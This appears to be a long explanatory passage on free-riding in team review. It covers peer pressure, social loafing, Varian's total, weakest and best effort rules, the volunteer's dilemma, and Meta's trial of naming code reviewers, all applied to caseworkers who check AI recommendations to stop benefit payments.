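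A group's past also affected its results. Groups that had first gone through revenue sharing generally put in less effort under the next scheme than groups that started with that scheme. Groups whose average had fallen below 10 under revenue sharing began the next scheme about 19 points lower than those whose average had stayed above 30. But groups that moved from a better scheme to revenue sharing slackened however well they had done before. If an office lets a panel settle into skimming, a new bonus may therefore do less than it would have done at the start.

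### The garment factory

The best-known field result goes against the theorem. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team incentives and worker heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that switched over three years from paying each worker by the piece to paying groups by the piece. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although the theorem predicts less effort because workers now had to share the payment for each extra piece instead of keeping all of it.

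Group pay may raise output by encouraging workers to help each other. Under individual piece rates, a worker who stops to show a colleague a quicker method loses money, whereas under group pay both gain. Hamilton and colleagues found that teams of mixed ability produced more than uniform teams with the same average ability. This could be because the faster workers taught the slower ones, or because they could insist on a higher pace as a condition of staying.

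The more productive workers tended to join teams first, although many of them earned less there, which suggests that they liked working in a team. The gains were largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more of the plant followed. Because the 14% gain came from a change that began with willing and able workers, an employer who assigns everyone to teams at once may not see the same gain.

Neither explanation applies well to the two caseworkers. They check the same file separately, so neither can clear the other's backlog, and discussing a file before giving their verdicts would make their mistakes less independent. They could still teach each other between files, for instance by reviewing missed errors at the end of the week.

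Mutual help may be only part of the explanation, though. In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared equal sharing with individual piece rates and a winner-takes-all prize. People worked independently on real tasks, and each person's output was identifiable. Equal sharing produced the highest team output, contrary to the standard theory. Nalbantian and Schotter's students paid francs for effort instead of doing real work, and perhaps people who do real work for a team respond to something besides money.

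### Peer pressure

Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear proposed in 1992 that one such thing is peer pressure, and added it to the partnership model. Each member still receives a share of the output and bears the cost of his or her own effort, but now also suffers a penalty *P*, measured in money, that shrinks as the member works harder. With equal shares among *n* members, a member stops where

(1/*n*) · ∂*x*/∂*e* − ∂*P*/∂*e* = *v*′(*e*).

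The left-hand side is the member's share of the extra output plus the reduction in pressure from the extra effort. Since *P* falls as effort rises, −∂*P*/∂*e* is positive, and the member works harder than they would for the share alone.

In Nalbantian and Schotter's groups, a unit of effort at the efficient level cost a member 1.5 francs and earned that member 0.25. Peer pressure would have had to make up the other 1.25 francs, which is what the unit was worth to the other five members combined. A member who cared about colleagues' losses as much as his or her own would need no further incentive.

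Guilt puts pressure on people even when nobody is watching, but shame requires a witness. Colleagues have reason to press each other to work only if they can see who is slacking and lose something by it. Group pay meets the second condition, so although it weakens each member's own incentive to work, it also gives members a motive to watch each other. That motive is weakened too, because anyone who confronts a lazy colleague bears all the awkwardness and gets only a share of the benefit.

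Even weak peer pressure can reduce free-riding. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti built a virtual workplace in which free-riding was widespread under team pay, as Holmström would expect. They then let team members monitor one another anonymously, with no physical contact or verbal threats, and found strong evidence that peer pressure can overcome free-riding.

Peer pressure can also hold effort down. If people feel uncomfortable only when they do less than their colleagues, the same pay can sustain either a group where everybody works hard or one where everybody skims. That would fit the lasting effect of a bad start in Nalbantian and Schotter's groups, though their students could not see who had done what.

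### Whether two caseworkers can put pressure on each other

Two people who check a file separately cannot see each other reading. If the office later shows them each other's verdicts, they can look for files that one blocked and the other confirmed, where the second reader may have missed an error. At the rates in the earlier example, a careful reader of 100 files will catch about 4.5 errors that a skimming colleague missed, but only 0.9 that another careful reader missed. After a few hundred files, the difference would be hard to overlook.

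A caseworker who also skims catches about 2.5 errors that a skimming colleague missed, and so learns less about that colleague's work. When both skim, neither has much evidence against the other or much standing to complain.

Whether caseworkers lose money from each other's shirking depends on the penalty. If everyone who confirmed a wrongful stop pays 100 euros, a colleague's skimming costs a careful reader 40 cents per file and a skimmer 2 euros. The careful reader is therefore best placed to notice the shirking but has the least reason to object to it. If the office instead charges each caseworker for every error he or she personally misses, a colleague's skimming costs the others nothing, and they have no motive to press that colleague to read carefully. The loss of peer pressure is tolerable because the personal penalty already makes careful reading worthwhile.

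With the joint penalty, careful reading costs 1.80 euros more per file than it saves when the colleague is also careful, so avoiding the colleague's disapproval would have to be worth at least that much to keep both reading carefully. That seems a lot to expect when the colleague never sees the reading done, although professional conscience might provide some of the incentive.

### How large social loafing is

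Psychologists have studied the same behaviour without pay schemes by comparing how hard people work alone and in a group. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes an account by Kravitz and Martin (1986) in which effort falls as a group grows because people think their contribution is less noticeable or less necessary. The first reason corresponds to lost attribution and the second to substitute checks, so loafing can occur without a diluted bonus.

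A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams concluded that loafing is "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*). The average difference in effort between people working alone and people working in groups was 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person working alone would outwork a randomly chosen group member about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 without loafing.

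That is a real loss, but it doesn't show whether two reviewers catch fewer errors than one. That depends on how many errors the missing effort would have caught, and we can't calculate that from a standardised difference in effort without knowing the task.

Karau and Williams found that several conditions, including how meaningful the task was, made a large difference to how much people loafed. Loafing tended to vanish when individual contributions could be judged in the group as well as alone. It also tended to vanish when people expected their colleagues to do badly, presumably because their own work then mattered more.

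The last finding seems to conflict with the "sucker effect", which Simply Psychology describes. Norbert Kerr found that people sharply cut their own effort when paired with a partner they believed to be capable but lazy, even when the task needed that effort. Both findings can hold if people will cover for a colleague who can't do the work but resent covering for a lazy one. A caseworker who sees an experienced colleague confirm forty files in ten minutes may therefore speed up too, even though the files now need more care.

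Being able to judge each person's contribution is the easiest condition for an office to arrange, but it takes more than recording who gave which verdict. The log looks the same whether both caseworkers confirm a wrong recommendation or a correct one, so the office can evaluate them only if it later finds out which recommendations were wrong, for example through appeals or by having someone reread a sample.

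## Varian's reliability game: total effort, weakest effort and best effort

In Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment, a computer added up the six students' numbers, so a student who typed 0 lowered the total only by what that student would have contributed. Reviewers' efforts can also be complements, when each person checks part of a file, or substitutes, when everyone reads all of it. Who works, and whether an extra person helps, depends on how the efforts combine.

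A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) noted that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what each person supplies, and he worked out alternatives. Under his weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest amount anyone supplies, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, it gets only the largest amount, as when anyone might win a single prize for everybody. He concluded that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and worse under the best-shot rule.

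Two decades later, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Varian illustrates the rules with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the total work the builders put into one wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

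A benefits office could arrange its reviews in any of these ways. If caseworkers each telephone employers and request records for the same file, then pool their evidence, the review depends on total effort. If each caseworker checks a different part of the file, and a fault in any part would get the decision overturned, it depends on the weakest effort. A panel in which one objection stops the decision is closest to best effort, because its most careful reader may find every fault.

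In the model, person *i* gains *vᵢ* if the system works, and each unit of effort costs that person *cᵢ*. The probability that the system works, *P*, rises with the combined effort *F*, but each further unit of *F* raises it by less than the last. Everyone therefore maximises

*vᵢP*(*F*) − *cᵢxᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the person's own effort. Somebody working alone stops where *vᵢP*′(*x*) = *cᵢ*. Call that effort *x̄ᵢ*. It is higher for people who have more to gain relative to what effort costs them. Nobody here divides a fixed output, as Holmström's partners did, so a newcomer does not dilute anyone's stake. Any loss of effort comes from the way the efforts combine.

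### Total effort

When efforts add up, each person wants the total to reach *x̄ᵢ*, whoever supplies it. If a colleague supplies less than *x̄ᵢ*, the person adds the rest, and otherwise does nothing. Varian shows that the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides.

Total effort is always too low because the person doing the work ignores what the others gain from it. The wrong person may also be doing the work. For example, a slow caseworker who cares a great deal about wrongful stops may do all the checking while a quicker colleague, who cares less, does none.

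Adding an identical person leaves total effort unchanged. Suppose that every hour spent on a file removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, and that a lone caseworker stops when 10% of the original errors are left. Two or ten such caseworkers would together also stop at 10%. The efficient level of remaining errors falls to 5% for two caseworkers and 1% for ten, because each hour benefits more people.

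The same result holds when two people check the file separately and their misses are independent. Their miss rates then multiply, so two hours by one reader and three by the other are as effective as five hours by a single reader. This is Cheng's borderline case, in which the elasticity is exactly 1 and adding a reviewer neither raises nor lowers total scrutiny.

If people differ, a larger group helps a little. The keenest or quickest member sets the total effort, and a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually keen or quick. Varian therefore expects reliability to rise with group size in this case.

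Varian also considers the case where one person moves first and the other can see the first one's effort. The first can do nothing and leave the job to the second. Reliability is never higher than when both choose at once, and it may be lower if the more motivated person goes first. Varian therefore advises letting the less motivated person go first. That person will do nothing, and the other will do the whole job to a higher standard. However, this only works if the second caseworker can see how much effort the first put in, and a verdict on a screen does not show that.

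### Weakest effort

When only the smallest effort counts, nobody gains by working harder than the least careful colleague. Each person therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to *x̄ᵢ*. Every common level of effort from zero to the lowest *x̄ᵢ* in the group is a Nash equilibrium. If reviewers expect each other to be careless, none of them gains by reading one part carefully.

Varian considers the best of these equilibria the likely one, since everybody prefers it. Under that assumption, identical people do not free-ride. Raising the standard by one unit requires one more unit of effort from each member and benefits them all equally, so they all prefer the same level, whatever the size of the group.

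When people differ and the result depends on the weakest effort, the least careful member sets the miss rate, so larger teams do worse. Suppose caseworkers working alone would stop checking at miss rates spread evenly between 5% and 15%, or 10% on average. If four of them pooled their hours, the most careful would set the standard, and the team would miss about 7% of errors on average. If they split the file into parts, the least careful would set it, and the team would miss about 13%.

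Varian's reasoning depends on people finding the best equilibrium, and the most famous test of that went badly. In an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. The payment in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (the smallest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the person's own number).

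Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds, and after each round people learned only their own payment. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of such experiments, reports that choices fell quickly to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. Other laboratories found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14.

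Effort collapses in this game because people doubt that the others will choose high effort. This is not free-riding, since nobody gains from a colleague's work without matching it. Suppose that the others will each choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then earns more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With a single partner, that means the partner must be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, if the others decide independently, each of the 15 must be about 95.5% likely to do so.

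Pairs did better, as this arithmetic suggests. Two people who played together repeatedly reached the efficient outcome, but people who met a new random partner each round did not. Two caseworkers who regularly split files between them may therefore keep up a high standard that caseworkers with changing partners would not.

In four of the six sessions, van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a number above the minimum, and the groups moved quickly to the efficient outcome. When the cost returned, the groups fell back to an inefficient one. Similarly, if an office makes careful checking easier for a few weeks, perhaps by cutting the caseload, the habit may not last after the change ends.

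Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless think such failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Later experimenters got better results by making the efficient outcome more valuable, making effort cheaper, or letting people play more rounds for smaller stakes. In a related game for two people, failure was common when the players could not communicate and disappeared when both could send messages beforehand. This is encouraging for a file split into parts, since caseworkers who read different pages can agree on a standard without picking up each other's mistakes.

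Large groups can also keep a good standard if they reach it while they are small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber used the same game with 40 cents taken off every payment. Groups that started large never coordinated efficiently, but some that started small did so even after growing large, when the newcomers knew the group's history. An office might therefore do better to start with two people and add others one at a time than to start with a team of ten. Bonuses can also rule out the bad equilibria when tasks are complementary, though sometimes only by paying identical people different amounts.

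Taking turns also helps here. Varian shows that if the second person can see the first's effort before choosing, only the best equilibrium survives, because the first knows that the second will match any reasonable effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people choose in sequence. Theory predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and they report that the experiments strongly confirmed this. Their result is consistent with the collapse in van Huyck's groups, whose members could not see what anyone else was choosing.

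### Best effort

If only the largest effort counts, any smaller effort is wasted, so one person works at *x̄ᵢ* and the rest do nothing. Adding an identical reviewer again changes nothing, except that one more person would benefit from a better review.

Best effort is not quite equivalent to total effort, although an early workshop version of Varian's paper treats it that way, with the person who has the most to gain relative to cost doing the work. Under total effort, a keen caseworker can improve on a colleague's reading by adding a little to it, but under best effort they must start again from the first page and do more than the colleague did before anything improves.

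Suppose one caseworker, working alone, would stop when 10% of errors remained, and a colleague would stop at 12%. Under total effort, the keener caseworker adds enough work to the colleague's to bring the figure down to 10%. Under best effort, the keener caseworker would have to do a complete second reading to remove another 2% of the errors, and the effort would be more than eleven times the gain. The keener caseworker therefore leaves the job to the colleague, even though the result is a little worse. Two equilibria are possible, one for each person who might do the work, and the caseworkers have to guess which one they are in. This problem is worst when each person can only act or not act and one volunteer is enough, because everyone may then wait for somebody else.

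A panel in which one objection stops the decision fits the best-effort case exactly only if the more careful reader sees everything the less careful reader sees. If their misses are partly independent, a second reading can catch problems the first missed, and the panel lies between best effort and total effort.

### Who should pay when an error gets through

Varian also works out what fine would bring effort up to the efficient level. For total effort, only the person who can prevent failure most easily should be fined, by an amount equal to what the others lose. If a wrongful stop would cause two caseworkers a loss worth 100 euros each, the one who reads files more easily should pay a further 100 when it happens, and so will weigh the full 200 euros against the effort. The other pays no fine and does no checking. Lawyers call this the doctrine of the least-cost avoider. Varian cites the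 legal scholar Steven Shavell's warning that the doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances, of which total effort is one.

The fine could also go to the other caseworker as compensation. That caseworker would then lose nothing when an error got through and would have no reason to check, which does no harm if the efficient plan requires no effort from them. But if the compensation is too generous, they may want the error to get through, as Holmström's outside owner might.

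Compensation regardless of fault fails in the weakest-effort case, because everybody's part has to be good. A caseworker who is fully compensated has no reason to read his or her own pages, and the whole review is then only as good as that part. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court or employer sets a standard of care at the efficient level, and a person pays the others' losses only if he or she falls short of it. A caseworker whose colleague meets the standard does best to meet it too. With the standard set, everyone also knows which of the many equilibria to expect. Varian adds that the rule gives the right incentive however the efforts combine.

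A negligence rule requires knowing how much care each person took, and the benefits office cannot see that. It could log which records each caseworker opened, but people can open a record without reading it. Fining people for the errors they missed does not require knowing how carefully they read.

### Two reviewers and one file

An invented game shows how much it matters whose misses the office penalises. It is close to Cheng's model, but its cost of effort is simple enough to give exact answers. A file contains an error. Each of two reviewers chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs *ke*²/2 and catches the error with probability *e*, independently of the other reviewer. One objection stops the decision. If the error passes, a reviewer loses *L*. Let *r* = *L*/*k*, the loss relative to the cost of effort, and assume *r* is below 1, so that neither reviewer finds full effort worthwhile.

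A lone reviewer minimises *L*(1 − *e*) + *ke*²/2. The marginal benefit of effort is *L* and its marginal cost is *ke*, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *L*/*k* = *r*.

Now add a second reviewer and let each bear the full loss if the error gets past both. If the colleague's effort is *f*, one's own effort matters only in the 1 − *f* of cases that the colleague misses. The best reply is therefore *e* = *r*(1 − *f*). The only pair of efforts in which both are replying best to each other is

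*e* = *f* = *r*/(1 + *r*).

The pair misses the error with probability 1/(1 + *r*)², and a lone reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *r*. The pair is more likely to miss it when (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)² is below 1, which simplifies to *r* + *r*² > 1, or *r* above about 0.618.

If the reviewers split the loss, each faces *L*/2, and the same steps give an effort of *r*/(2 + *r*). This pair does worse than a lone reviewer for every value of *r*. If each reviewer instead loses *L* for every error he or she misses, whether or not the colleague catches it, the colleague's effort does not affect the calculation and each chooses an effort of *r*.

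| Arrangement | *r* = 0.9: total effort | *r* = 0.9: errors caught | *r* = 0.3: total effort | *r* = 0.3: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two, each bearing the full loss | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Two, splitting the loss | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Two, each answering for own misses | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

When each reviewer bears the full loss, two reviewers always put in more total effort than one would, even when they catch fewer errors. At *r* = 0.9, their efforts add up to 0.947, but both catch the same error 22.4% of the time. The second catch adds nothing, so together they catch 72.3% of errors. A manager who counted the hours spent on reviews would wrongly conclude that the second reviewer had improved them.

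Two careful reviewers do worse together than one does alone. In Cheng's terms, the elasticity in this game is above 1 only for a reviewer who misses more than half of the errors. A careful reviewer can save a lot of effort by relaxing a little, since the last few errors take the most effort to catch. A reviewer who is barely trying saves very little by relaxing, so adding a second such reviewer helps.

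Adding more reviewers restores the catch rate only slowly. At *r* = 0.9, three reviewers who each bear the full loss catch 74% of errors, and ten catch 84%. It takes 22 to match a single reviewer. These figures assume that small amounts of effort are almost no burden. If just opening the file were a burden, some of the 22 would not review at all.

Making people answer for their own misses comes out far ahead in the table, but it assumes that the office learns of every miss. The office can learn of some misses when the two reviewers disagree on a file and it settles who was wrong. If both reviewers catch 90% of errors, nine in ten of each reviewer's misses are exposed in this way, but if both catch 30%, only three in ten are.

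An office that relied on these disagreements alone would therefore fail. A reviewer whose colleague catches a share *f* of errors would expect to be penalized for only that share of misses, and would choose an effort of *r* times *f*. Since *r* is below 1, each reviewer would choose less effort than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing.

Some errors must therefore come to light through appeals or rereading, but the share need not be large. At *r* = 0.9, if half of the errors that pass both reviewers later surface, each reviewer chooses an effort of 0.82 and the pair catches 97% of errors. If only a tenth surface, each chooses 0.47 and the pair catches 72%. A lone reviewer held responsible for only a tenth of the errors that got through would catch 9%.

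## The volunteer's dilemma and code review at Meta

For some checks, a person either opens the file or leaves it for a colleague. When one check is enough and several people could do it, each may wait for somebody else, and the file may go unchecked. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this situation as a game and linked it to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for people feeling less obliged to help when others could help too.

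### One volunteer is enough

Each of *N* people gains a benefit *B* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts bears a cost *C*, which is smaller than *B*, and a second volunteer bears the same cost without adding any benefit. Everyone chooses at the same time. A person who acts gets *B* − *C* for certain, while a person who doesn't act gets *B* if someone else acts and nothing otherwise.

A shared queue of files works in much the same way. Suppose an AI system recommends stopping a benefit payment, and the office sends the recommendation to five caseworkers, any of whom may check it. Checking takes effort worth 2 euros, and we assume for simplicity that it always exposes an error. One recommendation in ten is wrong, and if a wrong one goes through, each of the five bears a penalty worth 100 euros. A check is therefore worth 10 euros on average to every caseworker, including those who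 didn't check, and *C*/*B* is 0.2.

In the volunteer's dilemma, it is best to act if nobody else will and to stay passive if anybody else will, whereas in many social traps contributing nothing is best whatever the others do. It is therefore not an equilibrium for all five people to be sure to check, or for none of them to check. When identical people all behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to act with the probability that makes acting and staying passive equally good.

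Let *q* be the probability that a person stays passive. A passive person loses out only if the other *N* − 1 people are passive too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). The two choices are equally good when

*B* − *C* = *B*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), so that *q* = (*C*/*B*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The probability that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *N* times, which is (*C*/*B*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The table gives the results for *C*/*B* = 0.2.

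| People | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average number who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.13 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.20 | 1.61 |

A caseworker working alone always checks, and each added colleague makes it more likely that nobody does. A caseworker is indifferent between checking and not checking only if they believe there is a 0.2 probability that none of the others will check, however many others there are. The probability that nobody checks is therefore 0.2 times the caseworker's own probability of not checking, which approaches 1 as the group grows. This failure rate can never exceed *C*/*B*, which is 0.2 here, so a large group does little harm when checking is a small burden compared with the value of what it protects.

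The group also wastes effort. With five caseworkers, two or more check the same file just over half the time, and exactly one checks only a third of the time. Each caseworker can expect 8 euros from a file after the cost of effort. Diekmann points out that this is no more than a person can secure by always acting, so having colleagues brings no gain.

Diekmann considers a possible way out called superrationality. Each person reasons that the others are in the same position and will settle on the same probability of checking, and so picks the one that would be best if everybody used it. In the example, each of the five caseworkers would check 55% of the time, and only 2% of files would go unchecked. But a caseworker who expected this of the others would know there was a 96% chance that at least one of them would check, and would do better not to. Diekmann concludes that the game has a definite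 answer only if the players can talk freely beforehand.

### Naming one person

Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game has *N* other equilibria, in each of which one particular person acts and everyone else does nothing. If the caseworkers all expect Ana to check a file, the other four gain nothing by checking it too. Ana, knowing they will leave it to her, would lose 8 euros on average by skipping it. The file always gets exactly one check, which is the best the group can do. But as under Varian's best-effort rule, identical people have to guess which equilibrium they are in.

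Putting a reviewer's name on the file tells the group who should check it. This doesn't change how much effort checking takes or what penalties anyone faces. If the name is Ana's, nobody needs to watch whether she checks the file, because doing so is now in her own interest. This works only if her colleagues can see her name too. If Ana suspects that they don't know she was named, she may still hope that one of them will check.

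The office should also name one person rather than a shortlist. If it asks for either Ana or Ben to check the file, the other three will drop out, but Ana and Ben are then playing the two-person game, in which nobody checks 4% of the time. An office that wants two readings should name two people and require a verdict from each.

Naming a reviewer works only if the check is also worth that person's effort. If Ana is so busy that reading the file takes 12 euros' worth of effort to save her an average of 10, she will skip it even if she is named. She will also skip it if errors become so rare that a check saves her less than 2 euros on average.

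An office can't count on the obvious person, such as its quickest reader or most experienced caseworker, to step forward without being asked. Diekmann conjectured in 1993 that the person who gives up the least by acting is more likely to act if the equilibrium in which that person volunteers is also "risk dominant", which roughly means that it is the safer bet for people who are unsure what the others will do. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues examined this in theory and in an experiment in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* and found that it does not necessarily hold.

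### Whether larger groups fail more often

In the symmetric equilibrium, each person is less likely to act as the group grows, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the group is also more likely to end up with no volunteer.

Kopányi-Peuker recounts that psychologists began studying the bystander effect after newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 and done nothing, though later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, one person faked a seizure, and the real subjects were less likely to report it when they believed that more people were present. But each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment could not show whether having more bystanders made a victim less likely to get help at all.

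Diekmann's own experiments on his game, published in 1986, found fewer volunteers in larger groups, although more than the equilibrium predicted. Franzen's *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (1995) tested a much wider range of group sizes. He asked 203 people to decide once, by questionnaire, whether to volunteer in a group of a given size, and afterwards put them into groups and paid them. The benefit was 100 and the cost 50. The table compares his results, as reproduced in Goeree and Holt's *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (2005), with the equilibrium.

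| Group size | Volunteered | Predicted | Chance of no volunteer | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 0% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 1% | 0% | 50% |

People did volunteer less in larger groups. Franzen found no effect of group size in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where contributing nothing is the best choice however many others there are, so larger groups did not simply make people less cooperative. But volunteering fell much less than the theory predicts, and the chance of having no volunteer fell instead of rising. The volunteering rates are rough because each group size had only about 25 people. The chances of no volunteer match what those rates imply if people decide independently.

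Later experiments found much the same. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play for 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer.

Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros and secured 10 euros for everyone in the group. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, 20% in groups of 15, 23% in a group of 39 and 21% in a group of about 100. Volunteering dropped at first and then levelled off, whereas the equilibrium rate falls to about 1% in the largest group. At the higher cost, the rates were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%.

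A third of the groups of three had no volunteer when volunteering cost 5 euros, and 59% had none when it cost 8. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one. The groups of 15 earned over 90% of the maximum possible, compared with 61% for groups of three at the lower cost and 34% at the higher. Each of the two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, but when a fifth of people volunteer, a group of 100 is almost certain to have at least one volunteer.

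### Why a few stray volunteers matter

Goeree and Holt explain the gap by supposing that people are more likely to choose an option the higher its payoff relative to the alternative, but that distraction, a miscalculation or a sense of duty can lead them to choose the one with the lower payoff. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone's choices are noisy and everyone allows for the noise in others' choices.

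In a common version, a person acts with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−λ*D*)), where *D* = *B*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) − *C*.

*D* is the average gain from acting instead of staying passive, and λ measures how sharply people respond to that gain. If λ is zero, everyone is equally likely to act or stay passive. If λ is very large, people almost always choose the better option, and the equilibrium approaches Diekmann's.

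At Diekmann's equilibrium, *D* is exactly zero. In a group of 12 where each person should volunteer 12% of the time, one person loses nothing by volunteering 20% of the time, or always, if the others stay at 12%. Small influences that the theory leaves out can therefore greatly change how often people volunteer, and noise pushes the rate towards one half. In large groups, this produces more volunteers than predicted, and even a few extra make it unlikely that nobody volunteers.

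*Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* re-analyses the 2017 data, estimates λ at about 11 and gives the volunteering rates that this value implies. In that experiment everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so *C*/*B* was 0.25. The chances of no volunteer in the table are calculated from the volunteering rates.

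| Group size | Diekmann's equilibrium: each volunteers | Nobody does | Noisy choice: each volunteers | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

Noise makes pairs fail more often, because it lowers their volunteering rate from 75% towards 50%, but groups of 12 fail only a third as often as they would without it. Goeree and Holt prove that with any noise, the chance that nobody volunteers eventually falls to zero as the group grows. Someone who is certain that another person will act still loses only *C* by acting too, and some people will do so by mistake or by choice. With the estimated λ, about 10% would volunteer even with that certainty, so a group of 100 would almost certainly have at least one volunteer.

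Goeree and colleagues also found that people differed more than noise alone would explain, and they extended the model to include people who enjoy volunteering and people who dislike duplicating others' effort. The gap may have other causes. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models volunteers who make the job easier for each other. In that model, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done even without noise, if volunteering is easy enough.

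The experiments count against the strongest version of the warning, that a larger team of reviewers is more likely to leave a file unread. But they concern people who paid a few euros to press a button, once or for 20 rounds. A caseworker makes this choice many times a day, and the enthusiasm that kept volunteering above the prediction may not last. High volunteering also duplicates a lot of work. If 35% of 101 people volunteer, about 35 people do what one could have done.

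Goeree and Holt describe a related result about juries, which applies even if reading the file takes no effort. When a conviction must be unanimous, a single vote to acquit prevents it, just as one objecting caseworker can keep a benefit in payment. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who treats that as evidence of guilt may vote to convict despite private doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that larger juries could therefore convict more innocent people. In laboratory experiments, people voted strategically, but the predicted effect of jury size did not appear. Two caseworkers could reason the same way if each assumed that the other's confirmation outweighed their own doubts.

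### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Players in Diekmann's game all choose once, at the same time. Colleagues who share a review queue can wait to see whether someone else does the review, so their reluctance may delay reviews rather than leave files permanently unread.

Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. The round ended as soon as somebody did, and everyone got the benefit. About 84% of the groups found a volunteer, more than the equilibrium predicts. But in about two thirds of those groups the volunteer came forward only in the last moments, so looking only at whether the groups succeeded would miss most of the free-riding.

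Engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook, suspected a similar problem in their code reviews. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes how the reviews work. An engineer who has changed the software asks particular colleagues, or a whole team, to review the change. Reviewers read it, ask questions and accept or reject it. Once at least one reviewer accepts it, the change goes on to further testing and then into use.

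Meta's engineers share a single code repository, so they often change code that belongs to another team without knowing who there should review it. Many then send the change to the whole team. Rigby and colleagues worried that each member would think "someone else will probably review this."

### The trial at Meta

In spring 2023, Meta ran a randomised trial with 12,500 developers. For half of them, a change sent to a team for review went only to the team, as before. For the other half, the software also named one person, picked at random from the three colleagues it ranked most suitable. The ranking came from a model trained on past reviews. It gave most weight to how long a colleague had spent looking at the developer's earlier changes and how many review requests that colleague had received, and much less to whether the colleague had worked on the same files. In an earlier trial on 82,000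 changes, one of the model's top three suggestions commented or acted on the change 73% of the time.

Naming a person reduced the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. That time includes waiting and active reviewing but not the time authors spent reworking their changes. To check whether reviewers were rushing, Rigby and colleagues also measured how long reviewers spent on the review page and found no statistically significant difference. Meta then adopted the practice for every change that an author sends only to a team.

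One engineer objected that naming people would take their time away from other reviews. Rigby and colleagues checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those took.

The researchers conclude that the bystander effect is real and that naming a reviewer largely removes it. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this result, but naming may have worked in other ways too. It tells the code's author whom to remind, and it helps with lost attribution by making a long delay one identifiable person's fault. The software also chose somebody suitable, so the team didn't have to work out who was qualified. The trial compared only two arrangements, so it can't separate these effects. A third group, with reviewers named at random from the whole team, would have shown how much the software's choice of person contributed.

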